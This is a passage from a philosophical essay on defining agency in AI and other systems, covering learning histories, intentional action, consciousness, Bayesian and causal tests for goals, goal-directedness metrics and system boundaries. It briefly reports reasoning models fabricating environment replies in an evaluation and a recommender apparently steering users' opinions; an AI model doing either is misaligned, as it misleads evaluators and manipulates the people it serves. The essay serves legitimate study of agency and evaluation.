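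Software is more controversial. Anandi Hattiangadi told the Montréal symposium that today's large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, because they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data. Facal reports that she also warned against treating a resemblance in behaviour as evidence of agency. List and Pettit could accept the warning, since their account concerns internal states as well as behaviour. But describing a program as statistical doesn't settle whether it has beliefs, just as describing the brain as electrochemical doesn't settle whether people do. A more informative test would be to change one stored item, such as the traveller's budget, and see whether the program's searches, comparisons and purchases all change to fit.

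### Where the goal comes from

Some writers accept that AI systems have states of this kind but deny that the goals are the systems' own. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current systems lack genuine agency partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", though they don't rule out future systems. In Montréal, Marion Korosec-Serfaty contrasted natural beings, which have an internal source of purpose, with artefacts, which get their purposes from people. Jeff Sebo warned there against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are themselves shaped by biology and upbringing. There could still be a difference between having a goal and merely serving somebody else's, and Butlin tries to explain it by how a system learns.

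On Butlin's "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. It must respond differently to different inputs, at least some of the time, because of a process that includes learning. That process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet meets the first condition but not the second. In training, it receives the correct label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next.

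Reinforcement learning is different. A system receives a numerical reward after each action and has to learn which actions lead to the most reward overall. Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games with the score as its reward. It estimates the value, Q(s, a), of taking action *a* in state *s*, and corrects the estimate by moving it in the direction of the following error:

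R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose a system can open a door for 1 point, which ends the game, or walk down a corridor for 0 points. In the room beyond the corridor, pressing a button earns 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by the full error. Once it has pressed the button, its estimate for that action is 10. The next time it takes the corridor, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for the corridor rises to 9, while its estimate for the door is at most 1. It will then give up the immediate point because of what the corridor makes possible, which is the instrumental behaviour that Butlin requires.

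In 2022, Butlin concluded that the foundation models behind chatbots were not agents, because they had learned to predict the next word of existing text and their outputs during that training had no effect on their later inputs. This conclusion depends on how a model is trained, so it doesn't extend to every language model. Butlin noted that developers sometimes refined these models by reinforcement learning, which Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls the basis for agency in artificial systems. A booking program could meet Butlin's conditions if developers rewarded its model for completing whole bookings, but not if the model were trained only to predict text.

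This view's reliance on history is awkward. Suppose that engineers record what a reinforcement learner does in every state of a game, then use supervised learning, AlexNet's method, to train a second system to copy it. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, even if the two play identically. He argues that we cannot distinguish AlexNet from DQN by present causes alone, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. They differ, he says, in why each came to produce its outputs.

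That difference is real, and it may well matter for deciding whose goal the system pursues, but anyone playing against the copy has to expect the same moves from it. Requiring a history of learning also excludes a robot that engineers have programmed to move efficiently through a maze, as well as the vacuum cleaner with a fixed program. Settling whose goal a system pursues does not seem a good enough reason to exclude these from a definition concerned with what systems do.

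### Acting for a reason

Davidson's view that beliefs and desires cause actions is the main source of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory of action. In a 1963 paper, he asked what distinguishes the reason someone *acted on* from a reason she merely had. For example, a woman turns on a lamp to read. She may also want to annoy her brother, who is trying to sleep, and know that the light will annoy him, even though that isn't why she turned it on. Davidson answered that only the reason she acted on caused her action. This difference is hard to explain on rival accounts.

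One old objection is that wanting to turn on a lamp can't cause someone to turn it on, because the two are logically connected and causes must be logically independent of their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* gives a counterexample. Skin irritation counts as sunburn only if too much sun caused it, so sunburn is logically connected to the sun that causes it.

Davidson himself raised a harder problem, which is that a desire and a belief can cause the movement they would justify without making it intentional. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that he lets go, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Similarly, a program's plan to buy a ticket might overload its memory and cause a restart that happens to submit the half-finished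 order. The usual reply is that the mental states must cause the action in the right way, for example by guiding it as it unfolds. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell this out fully, and the requirement remains somewhat vague.

His theory clearly counts adult humans as agents. It excludes cats if we also accept his view that a creature without language has no beliefs. Without that view, his theory is close to List and Pettit's, but it also requires that the states produce the behaviour in a particular way.

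In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe began with a different feature of intentional action, that people know what they are doing without having to observe it. A woman writing a letter can say so at once if asked, and can usually say why. Anscombe compared this knowledge to a shopper's list, in contrast to the record kept by a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper buys margarine when both the list and the record say butter, his mistake is in what he bought, not in the list, while the detective's mistake is in the record.

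Davidson objected that a man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is coming out, though if it does, he has made it intentionally. Anscombe's defenders can say that he knows he is making copies, and that a faint tenth sheet is a failure of performance, like buying margarine when the shopping list says butter. This seems fair, although it leaves unclear how much he has to know.

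A booking program has something like the shopper's list. If its plan specifies a morning flight and it buys an evening one, the mistake is in the purchase rather than the plan. But a plan can set a standard for the program's actions without being knowledge, and whether the program knows its plan raises the dispute about beliefs again. A fluent answer to "why?" doesn't settle this, because the explanation may have had no part in what the program did. An animal's inability to answer doesn't show that it lacks intentions either. Anscombe allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, even though it cannot express it.

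### Whether an agent must be conscious

The best reason to require consciousness is that an aim seems to need someone to whom the outcome matters. If nothing is ever good or bad from a system's own point of view, it arguably only carries out the aims of others.

Patricia Gautrin used David Chalmers's philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, to consider whether agency requires experience. If it does, the zombie is not an agent, and sophisticated AI systems may not be either. She contrasted this with the functionalist view that processing information and weighing alternatives are enough, which she defended for moral decisions. The zombie seems to support the functionalist view. It would keep appointments and change its plans when a train was late, so if we denied that it ever acted, we would need a new word for what it was doing.

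People also change gear or scratch an itch without noticing. A defender of the requirement can reply that the agent has to be conscious but doesn't have to attend to every action. This answers the objection for people but not for companies, which have no experiences of their own. Requiring consciousness would also leave it undecided whether bacteria and software are agents, because consciousness has no widely accepted computational equivalent, as Tegan Maharaj pointed out at the symposium. She thought the kinds of agency that matter for safety and governance don't require consciousness.

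The requirement is slightly easier to apply if we distinguish two kinds of consciousness. *Agency in Humans and AI* separates phenomenal consciousness, which includes sights, pains and pleasures, from access consciousness, the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide thought and action. It finds little reason at present to think AI systems have phenomenal consciousness, but suggests that a system with a model of itself may have the beginnings of access consciousness. Investigators could look for such a model, but requiring one would exclude the simplest organisms.

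The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues link agency to consciousness through integrated information theory. The theory assigns a system a number, Φ, that measures how far the system's effects on itself exceed those of its parts taken separately. Barzegar and colleagues describe this as involving only a minimal consciousness, without self-awareness. They reject even that, arguing that modelling can define agency without any claim about consciousness. Φ has the advantage of being exact, at least for small systems whose wiring is known. But it could measure how unified a system is without measuring experience, and a definition of agency doesn't need to depend on whether it measures both.

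### Choosing a reading for physical and software systems

A definition meant for both robots and programs shouldn't require consciousness, language or Anscombe's kind of self-knowledge. Each requirement would either exclude machines and simple animals or make their status depend on a dispute that no test can yet resolve. Davidson's causal condition is worth keeping for questions about why a person did something, but it presupposes beliefs and desires, so it can't be used to determine which machines have them.

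The two weakest readings work better together than apart. Bare directedness admits the geyser, because an observer can choose an outcome to fit, and minimal modelling admits the magnetised iron, because it doesn't require any outcome at all. Combined, they give the stricter reading already suggested for the lawn sprinkler, under which a system must register a change in its circumstances and use that information to reach the same outcome anyway. This excludes the iron, which brings about no particular outcome. It also excludes the geyser, because although water under pressure will escape through another crack if something blocks the first, the geyser doesn't register the blockage or select another route, whereas the vacuum cleaner does both when it goes round a chair.

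On this reading, bacteria, cats, companies and the booking program meet the intentionality requirement, and we can say so without taking a view about their minds. The thermostat meets it too, so the proactivity requirement has to exclude it. The main drawback is that the predictive heating controller becomes an agent, because it adjusts its start time so that the house is still warm on time. Observers would also need careful rules for what counts as "registering" and "using" information if they are to agree.

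Someone who finds it absurd to call a heating controller an agent can require states that function as beliefs and desires, each able to combine with others. The controller fails this test because its record of the temperature serves only one goal. The booking program probably passes, as does a vacuum cleaner whose map serves several purposes. This reading of intentionality probably excludes bacteria. Applying it with confidence requires some access to a system's internal states, which the maker of a commercial program may refuse to give. Without that access, the intentional stance can still provide evidence from behaviour, but it cannot distinguish a system that has the required states from a good enough imitation.

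## Testing a system for goals

A robot vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and stops at its dock may have been trying to reach the dock, or it may have followed a rule for turning its wheels that happened to take it there. Both descriptions can be true of the same machine, so a test for goals needs a way to choose between them. One way is to compare how well each description explains what the system has already done. Another is to change what the system's actions do to the world and see whether its behaviour changes too.

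### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, took the first approach and turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description names what the system is optimising and leaves the observer to work out which actions would serve it. For a falling stone, the device description is better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone falls in a parabola. The agent description is better for the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only maps positions to moves, but its rule is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. The thermostat is borderline because "start heating if the room is below the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting"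 are about equally simple.

The observer begins with equal odds, then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be for a device, averaging over possible rules, and for an agent, averaging over possible goals. Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions and M_d its probability under the device descriptions. The agents may make mistakes. Each takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over values of ε.

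Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. A device could respond only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The values in the table are negative natural logarithms of the probability of each path, so a lower value means a better explanation.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability of agent |
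|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple device would probably have missed it. The path that changed direction was classified as an agent's only because the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent description scored 92.14, which was worse than the device description.

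The wall-follower's result depends on the list of goals. Someone might say it wants to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't one of the four. The random path shows a different limitation. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have produced a score of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score of either description. The device description was a poor explanation, but it still received a probability of 0.92 because the agent description was slightly worse.

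The experimenter also chose each path and steered the triangle along it, so the triangle's movements reflected the experimenter's goals, just as the piloted drone's reflected its pilot's. The method can detect goal-directed behaviour, but if a definition also requires autonomy, autonomy needs a separate test.

### An example with five steps

Suppose an object takes five steps straight to one of four possible goals, each in a different direction. The observer gives each goal a prior probability of 1/4 and expects each step towards the right goal with probability 0.9. The three wrong goals add almost nothing to the total, so

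P(path | agent) ≈ 0.25 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.148

A device that moves at random would take this path with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. If such a device is the only alternative and the priors are equal, the probability that the object is an agent is 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.001), or about 0.99.

The straight path is mostly evidence against random movement. A device that picks one of the four directions and keeps to it with probability 0.9 at each step would also take this path with probability 0.25 × 0.9⁵, so the probability that the system is an agent drops to 0.5. A longer straight path wouldn't help, because it would be equally likely under both descriptions.

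With an obstacle in the way, the only short route takes seven steps: five forward, one to the side and one back into line. An agent takes this route with probability 0.25 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.120. For the device, the two sideways steps are errors. If it makes each of its three possible errors equally often, each has probability 0.1/3, and it takes the route with probability 0.25 × 0.9⁵ × (0.1/3)², or about 0.00016. Seeing the system take this route raises the probability that it is an agent to 0.999.

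An object's detour around an obstacle shows only that it is not a device that keeps to one direction, since a device that turns at walls might also get round. The observer can then move the obstacle or the goal and try again. Each new layout that the object copes with may require another clause in the device's rule, while the explanation "it is heading for that goal" stays the same length.

The result therefore depends on how heavily the observer penalises long rules. Orseau and colleagues consider a general version in which any computer program can be a device and shorter programs are more probable. One such program could contain a general planner together with a goal. Describing an agent as a device would then add only a fixed penalty, however long the behaviour continued, and enough evidence would outweigh it. Penalising programs for computing time as well restores the difference between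 agents and devices, but if agent descriptions are not penalised for the time spent planning, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for agents to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective, which seems right because the observer has to choose the penalties.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so the method could mistake it for an agent. The method also works poorly on a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the rule for that choice is already too short to simplify by describing a goal.

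"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

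In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

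The causal graph for this example has three variables, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to the reward, which is whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" node for each variable, which represents the rule that determines it. The mechanism for position includes the chance of slipping, the mechanism for the reward includes the location of the cheese, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The first two mechanisms affect the decision rule, so the graph has an arrow from each of them to it. These arrows run backwards in a sense, because they show that the consequences of a choice help to determine the choice.

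The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can find out about it. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine putting the mouse on the grid repeatedly, with the change in force every time, until its behaviour settles. Moving the cheese once, without the mouse's knowledge, would not show whether the mouse adapts. If the participant were human, the experimenter could simply tell them about the change.

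### The discovery algorithm

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding agents in a system whose variables and mechanisms an experimenter can control:

1. Take two variables or mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow to it. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, stop the first mechanism's variable from affecting anything further on. If the second mechanism still responds, its response doesn't depend on those further effects.
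3. Restore those effects and stop the second mechanism's variable from affecting anything. If its mechanism no longer responds, it was responding because of what the variable could bring about.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, the variable whose mechanism responds is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it responds to is a goal. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

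Step 2 shows that the mouse's position is only a means, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Getting the cheese passes both checks, so the algorithm identifies it as the goal. Unlike the Bayesian method, the algorithm doesn't require the observer to start with a short list of goals, though the experimenter still has to choose the variables.

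Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct graph under five assumptions. Among other things, every agent must choose optimally after every intervention and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must also be able to set each mechanism at will. Real systems such as cats and companies don't meet these conditions, so for them the procedure provides evidence rather than proof. Another assumption is, roughly, that separate agents have separate goals. It fails when a human and a robot work towards a shared goal, and the algorithm then counts the pair as one agent.

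The method can help even when nobody runs the full procedure. For example, a program might recommend articles to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Earlier researchers had argued that such a program had no incentive to change the user's opinions, since it wasn't optimising real clicks. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people started reacting differently to the articles. If the developers had fitted the user model to past clicks, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. On their account, the program may then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its diagram seemed to show otherwise.

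### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a machine that cools the room when the thermostat switches it on. The thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the new machine, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it would therefore adapt, so the combined system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't once its developers have frozen it.

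They see this as an insight, since simple systems often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But it is awkward for a definition of a system that acts, because the system acting here is the thermostat, not its designer.

The definition is also stricter than the reading of intentionality that suits the three-property list. A vacuum cleaner with a fixed program meets that reading when it goes round a chair, because it is responding to different circumstances. But if a repairer accidentally reversed its wheel motors, it might drive away from the dock indefinitely, because it would need a different policy to cope.

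The weaker requirement seems better for the list, because proactivity already excludes the thermostat and the stricter requirement would also exclude the vacuum cleaner. Kenton and colleagues' test is still useful for finding out which outcome a system is directed at, since it separates the goal from the steps toward it.

A frozen policy can sometimes pass the stricter test too. If a traveller tells the booking program that an airline has accidentally swapped the "Confirm" and "Cancel" buttons on its site, the program may press the other button without retraining. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues put language models on the highest of four levels of adaptation, partly because users can teach them things in a prompt. The levels, which come from Dennett, are adaptation by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others.

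### Freedom, influence and adaptation

The same essay describes three features that agents share. Mr Jones has freedom in the sense that he can turn on his sprinkler or leave it off. He has influence because his decision affects how green the grass is. He also adapts, because he would water the lawn less if someone replaced it with a type of grass that needs less water. The essay calls adaptation the most important of the three, and without it the others are poor evidence of a goal. For example, a sprinkler whose valve sticks open on some days has two possible behaviours, both of which affect the grass.

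All three come in degrees. Adaptation can vary in speed, in how well it works, and in how many kinds of change it covers. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. Thermostats, if they adapt at all, also do so slowly, from one product to the next.

An experimenter can measure influence separately. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses empowerment, the quantity from the T-maze, to test whether different available actions lead to different futures outside the system. It includes control cases to prevent false positives. In one, the system has only one possible action, so it can look active without controlling anything. In another, the system follows a schedule set from outside, which an observer could mistake for its own choice. Similar controls would improve any test for goals. For example, an experimenter who tests a robot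 vacuum by moving the furniture around it could repeat the test with a wind-up toy to see how often the toy reaches the dock by luck.

A system could have all three features (freedom, influence and adaptation) and still do nothing until someone gave it an order, so a definition that requires proactivity has to test for it separately.

### Functional agency

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' work. A system has functional agency if it can generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes so that it does at least as well as before. The objective may come from someone else, so in Castelfranchi's terms the definition requires executive but not motivational autonomy.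 Miehling and colleagues treat each condition as a matter of degree and rate five systems.

| System | How it generates actions | Its model of outcomes | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the present temperature | None | Not at all |
| Self-driving car | Uses an estimate of the car's and surroundings' state | Effects of steering and braking | Adjusts to driving conditions |
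| Robotic gripper | Uses an estimate of the object's position | Effects of force and movement | Updates its policy after success or failure |
| Language model | Uses what the session has contained so far | Correlations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to its context |
| Human | Draws on flexible knowledge and beliefs | Can imagine what would have happened otherwise | Reflects on and changes how they learn |

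The thermostat fails two conditions and is not an agent. The language model's rating is harder to accept. A correlation between prompts and responses describes what text usually follows other text, which is not obviously a model of what the system's actions bring about, so a strict reader could say that the language model fails the second condition too. The rating also describes a model answering within a session, whereas in practice Miehling and colleagues use "agent" for a model with tools. A booking program can detect what happens after it presses a button, so there is a better case that it models the outcomes of its actions than there is for a language model without tools.

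To check whether a system represents outcomes, an investigator seems to have to look inside it. *Agency from a causal perspective* announces a result that may make this unnecessary, that a system needs a causal model to adapt. If so, a system that adapts well enough must have some such model, and the second condition would add little to the third.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing. The observer assumes whatever level of competence predicts the system best, so a clumsy system can still have a goal.

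Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that it wants the cheese, with the right level of competence, gives its actual moves an average log probability of

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect.

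A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 on this measure, because its failure to eat is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so scores for long and short tasks aren't directly comparable. When the goal is unknown, the observer can search a whole class of goals for the one that predicts best, but a larger class makes a good fit easier to find.

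Performance is a poor measure of goal-directedness, because a system may fail through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

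In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose two random blocks reach 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one. Its goal-directedness would be (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Everitt and colleagues estimate the model's ability by having it measure blocks in a separate task.

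The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models, most of which did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models usually fell short by taking too few measurements before building. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. All eight models are now old, and the tests left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the scores are of little use for judging current systems.

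The formula itself holds up better, but it can't identify agents because it takes the goal as given. A thermostat that always switched correctly would presumably score the full 1, since it would be doing everything it could. The formula measures how fully a system uses its abilities for a goal, which is useful to know about a booking program once other evidence suggests that the program has a goal.

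Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise the results of optimisation. In small simulated worlds of ten states, they compared policies that were optimal for randomly chosen rewards with policies chosen at random. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place, since the optimised policies did this less and tended to reach more states. They also trained copies of a language model, Llama-2-7B, either on every token of a text or on only one or a few tokens chosen at random. A classifier could tell the copies apart by their internal activity, even when they had learned from a different dataset. This second experiment relates to goals only by analogy, because learning from a few tokens resembles working for a rare reward.

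There are good reasons to examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), circumstances can hide what a system can do, as when the best poker player loses through bad luck. Systems can also perform equally well for different reasons, since some maximise a reward while others explore as wide a range of actions and states as they can and collect as much reward along the way. More recent evaluations of language-model agents combine behavioural and internal evidence, as the title of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) indicates.

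### Whether every system has a goal

The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sums up a more basic worry about all these tests. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give this worry a mathematical form in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows everything about a system's outward behaviour, including what it would do after any sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for a "teleo-environment", an imagined world with an event that counts as success. If nothing could do better in that world than the system does, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it lives there and wanting that success.

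Every system has at least one such interpretation, because we can imagine a world in which success is equally likely whatever the system does, so all behaviour is optimal. This interpretation is trivial, but McGregor and colleagues prove something stronger for deterministic systems, whose outputs are fully determined by what came before. For any such system, there is a world in which its behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour. In that world, the system can never succeed once it departs from its actual behaviour. Even a light switch could then be said to "believe" that it will fail forever unless it passes current exactly when someone presses it.

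Requiring the system's beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't exclude these interpretations. If a system is optimal for one imagined world, it is still optimal for an updated version of that world after it receives new information. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that success hasn't happened yet. This result holds for systems without memory limits but can fail for systems with limited memory.

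McGregor and colleagues call this result a kind of "no-go theorem". Being optimal for some goal does not set agents apart in a way an observer could detect. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they note that Orseau and colleagues start with well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and they question whether anyone can distinguish the two in this way, even in principle.

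Orseau and colleagues can reply that a goal has to be worth attributing. The goal "It must do exactly what it does" is at least as long as the device description it would replace, so an observer who penalises long descriptions will reject it. McGregor and colleagues largely accept this. They say their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and they suspect that limits on a system's memory and reasoning could help explain why. But the test still depends on an observer, who has to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of complexity.

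Another reply is to restrict what may count as a goal. The trick works because the success condition can refer to the system's own actions. If a goal has to be an outcome in the real world that different actions could bring about, such as a clean floor or a seat on a flight, then "press exactly these buttons in this order" doesn't qualify. Fixing the real environment alone would not be enough, since an observer could still invent a reward for exactly the moves the system makes. Kenton and colleagues' method largely avoids the problem by testing whether a system changes its policy when the effects of its actions change. A light switch doesn't, whatever beliefs someone attributes to it.

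The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice because no investigator knows everything a system would do. An investigator can write down a goal, change something and then watch. Suppose she predicts that a vacuum cleaner will reach its dock, and she puts a chair in its path. If the cleaner gets there by a route she has never seen, she has used the goal to predict something new. A goal constructed from the cleaner's past movements gives no prediction for this case until the cleaner has moved. The theorem still implies that not every fit between a goal and past behaviour is a discovery, so anyone who reports that a system has a goal should also report which goals and which simpler rules they compared.

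## Running the definition on cases

Two people can accept the same definition of agency and still disagree about a language-model agent, because one is judging the model and the other is judging the whole product built around it. Following a fixed procedure helps to expose such disagreements:

1. Draw the system boundary, the line that says which parts belong to the candidate agent and which to its surroundings.
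2. Fix the level of detail, meaning which features to record and over what period.
3. Judge autonomy, proactivity and intentionality.
4. Combine the three judgements into a verdict.
5. Compare the verdict with how people use the word "agent".
6. If the verdict is odd, revise the definition or accept the oddity.

The first step is to draw the system's boundary, because anyone who draws it last can usually find one that gives the verdict they want. The boundary also has to stay the same for all three properties. An advertisement might call a booking program autonomous because it picks its own web pages, which is a claim about the program alone. It might also call the program proactive because work on the summer trip began in January, but the traveller thought of starting so early, so that claim is true only of the program and the traveller together.

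### Where the agent ends

The flight-booking program has at least three possible boundaries. The narrowest contains only the language model, which takes in text and returns more text. A wider one adds the control loop, an ordinary program that passes the traveller's request to the model, runs any search the model specifies, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The widest also includes the traveller.

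The model alone fits the definition poorly. It runs only when the loop calls it, so it never starts anything. Its weights don't change between calls, and the list of earlier fares is in the text that the loop sends, so the program's memory is an input from outside the model.

If the boundary includes the loop, the tools and the stored text, the same list of fares becomes part of the system's own state. The system can use the list to choose the next search, and can try another airline if one site is down. Whether it takes any initiative depends largely on the loop. The model has no opportunity to do so if the loop shuts down after the purchase, but if the loop runs the model every morning, it can decide whether to look for a better fare.

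The program and the traveller together easily meet the definition, since she decided to go to Lisbon and nobody outside controls the pair. But she would meet it without the program, so we can't conclude anything about the program from this result. It helps to remove each part in turn and see whether the rest still qualifies. For questions about what the program does, the middle boundary seems best, because it is the smallest that contains everything carrying out the search.

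An assessor can also shift a system's boundary during an assessment without noticing. Wissuchek and Zschech judge that large models meet their four conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI. They call the models autonomous for producing output without step-by-step guidance, and adaptable partly because of continuous training. But developers do the training, so the judgement about adaptability needs a boundary that includes them. Developers can also retrain a simple image classifier, yet Wissuchek and Zschech credit systems of that type only with interactivity and limited autonomy.

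A robot's appearance is a poor guide to its agency. *Physical AI* contrasts two robot arms that could be mechanically similar. One repeats a set welding path. It may use sophisticated feedback to stay on the path, but its designers have specified the task, the sequence and nearly all its responses in advance, so it has little autonomy. The other receives a desired outcome, uses vision to choose a grasp, detects when the grasp fails and tries something else.

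The arm that chooses its grasp clearly has more autonomy and intentionality. It might still fail the three-property definition on proactivity, because trying another grasp only carries out the instruction. It would also need to show some initiative, such as clearing a space before the next box arrives.

Since the hardware doesn't explain the difference, *Physical AI* treats agency as a property of "the complete operational loop", which includes the decision-making part and its authority over the equipment. Software that only recommends an action to a factory worker is still a digital agent. To call the whole installation a physical agent, one has to include the equipment that acts and the measurements that check the result.

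*Physical AI* draws an agent's boundary according to what the system has authority to command, which outcomes it can observe, and how responsibility is divided between it and people or other systems. In one laboratory, a mobile robot carries samples between stations during a search for photocatalysts, substances that speed up reactions under light. The robot alone can be the agent that moves a vial, but the agent that conducts the search must also include the stations and the software that selects the experiments. The vial is outside the boundary in both cases because objects being worked on usually count as surroundings, even while the robot is holding them.

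The criteria also help to count agents. A delivery lorry and its drone can form one agent if a single controller is responsible for both the delivery and the drone's return. If each has independently assigned goals, it is more natural to count two agents.

The claim about the whole loop seems right for physical actions, since a planner can't lift anything without an arm. But the parts need not contribute equally. The robot would choose much the same grasp if its arm were replaced with a similar one, but new software could turn the grasping robot into the welding robot.

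### Choosing the level of detail

Once the boundary is in place, an observer has to decide what to record. A mechanic describes a taxi by its oil pressure and brake wear, while a dispatcher describes it by its position and whether it has a passenger. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call such a set of features a level of abstraction. They hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level, and they give three criteria to apply at whichever level one has chosen:

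- interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

They wanted to show that software, animals and organisations can do good or evil without free will or mental states, so none of the listed properties requires a mind.

One of their examples is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It has about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, containing coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. She removes the beads she drew if the machine loses, and puts them back with more of the same colours if it wins, so good moves become more likely.

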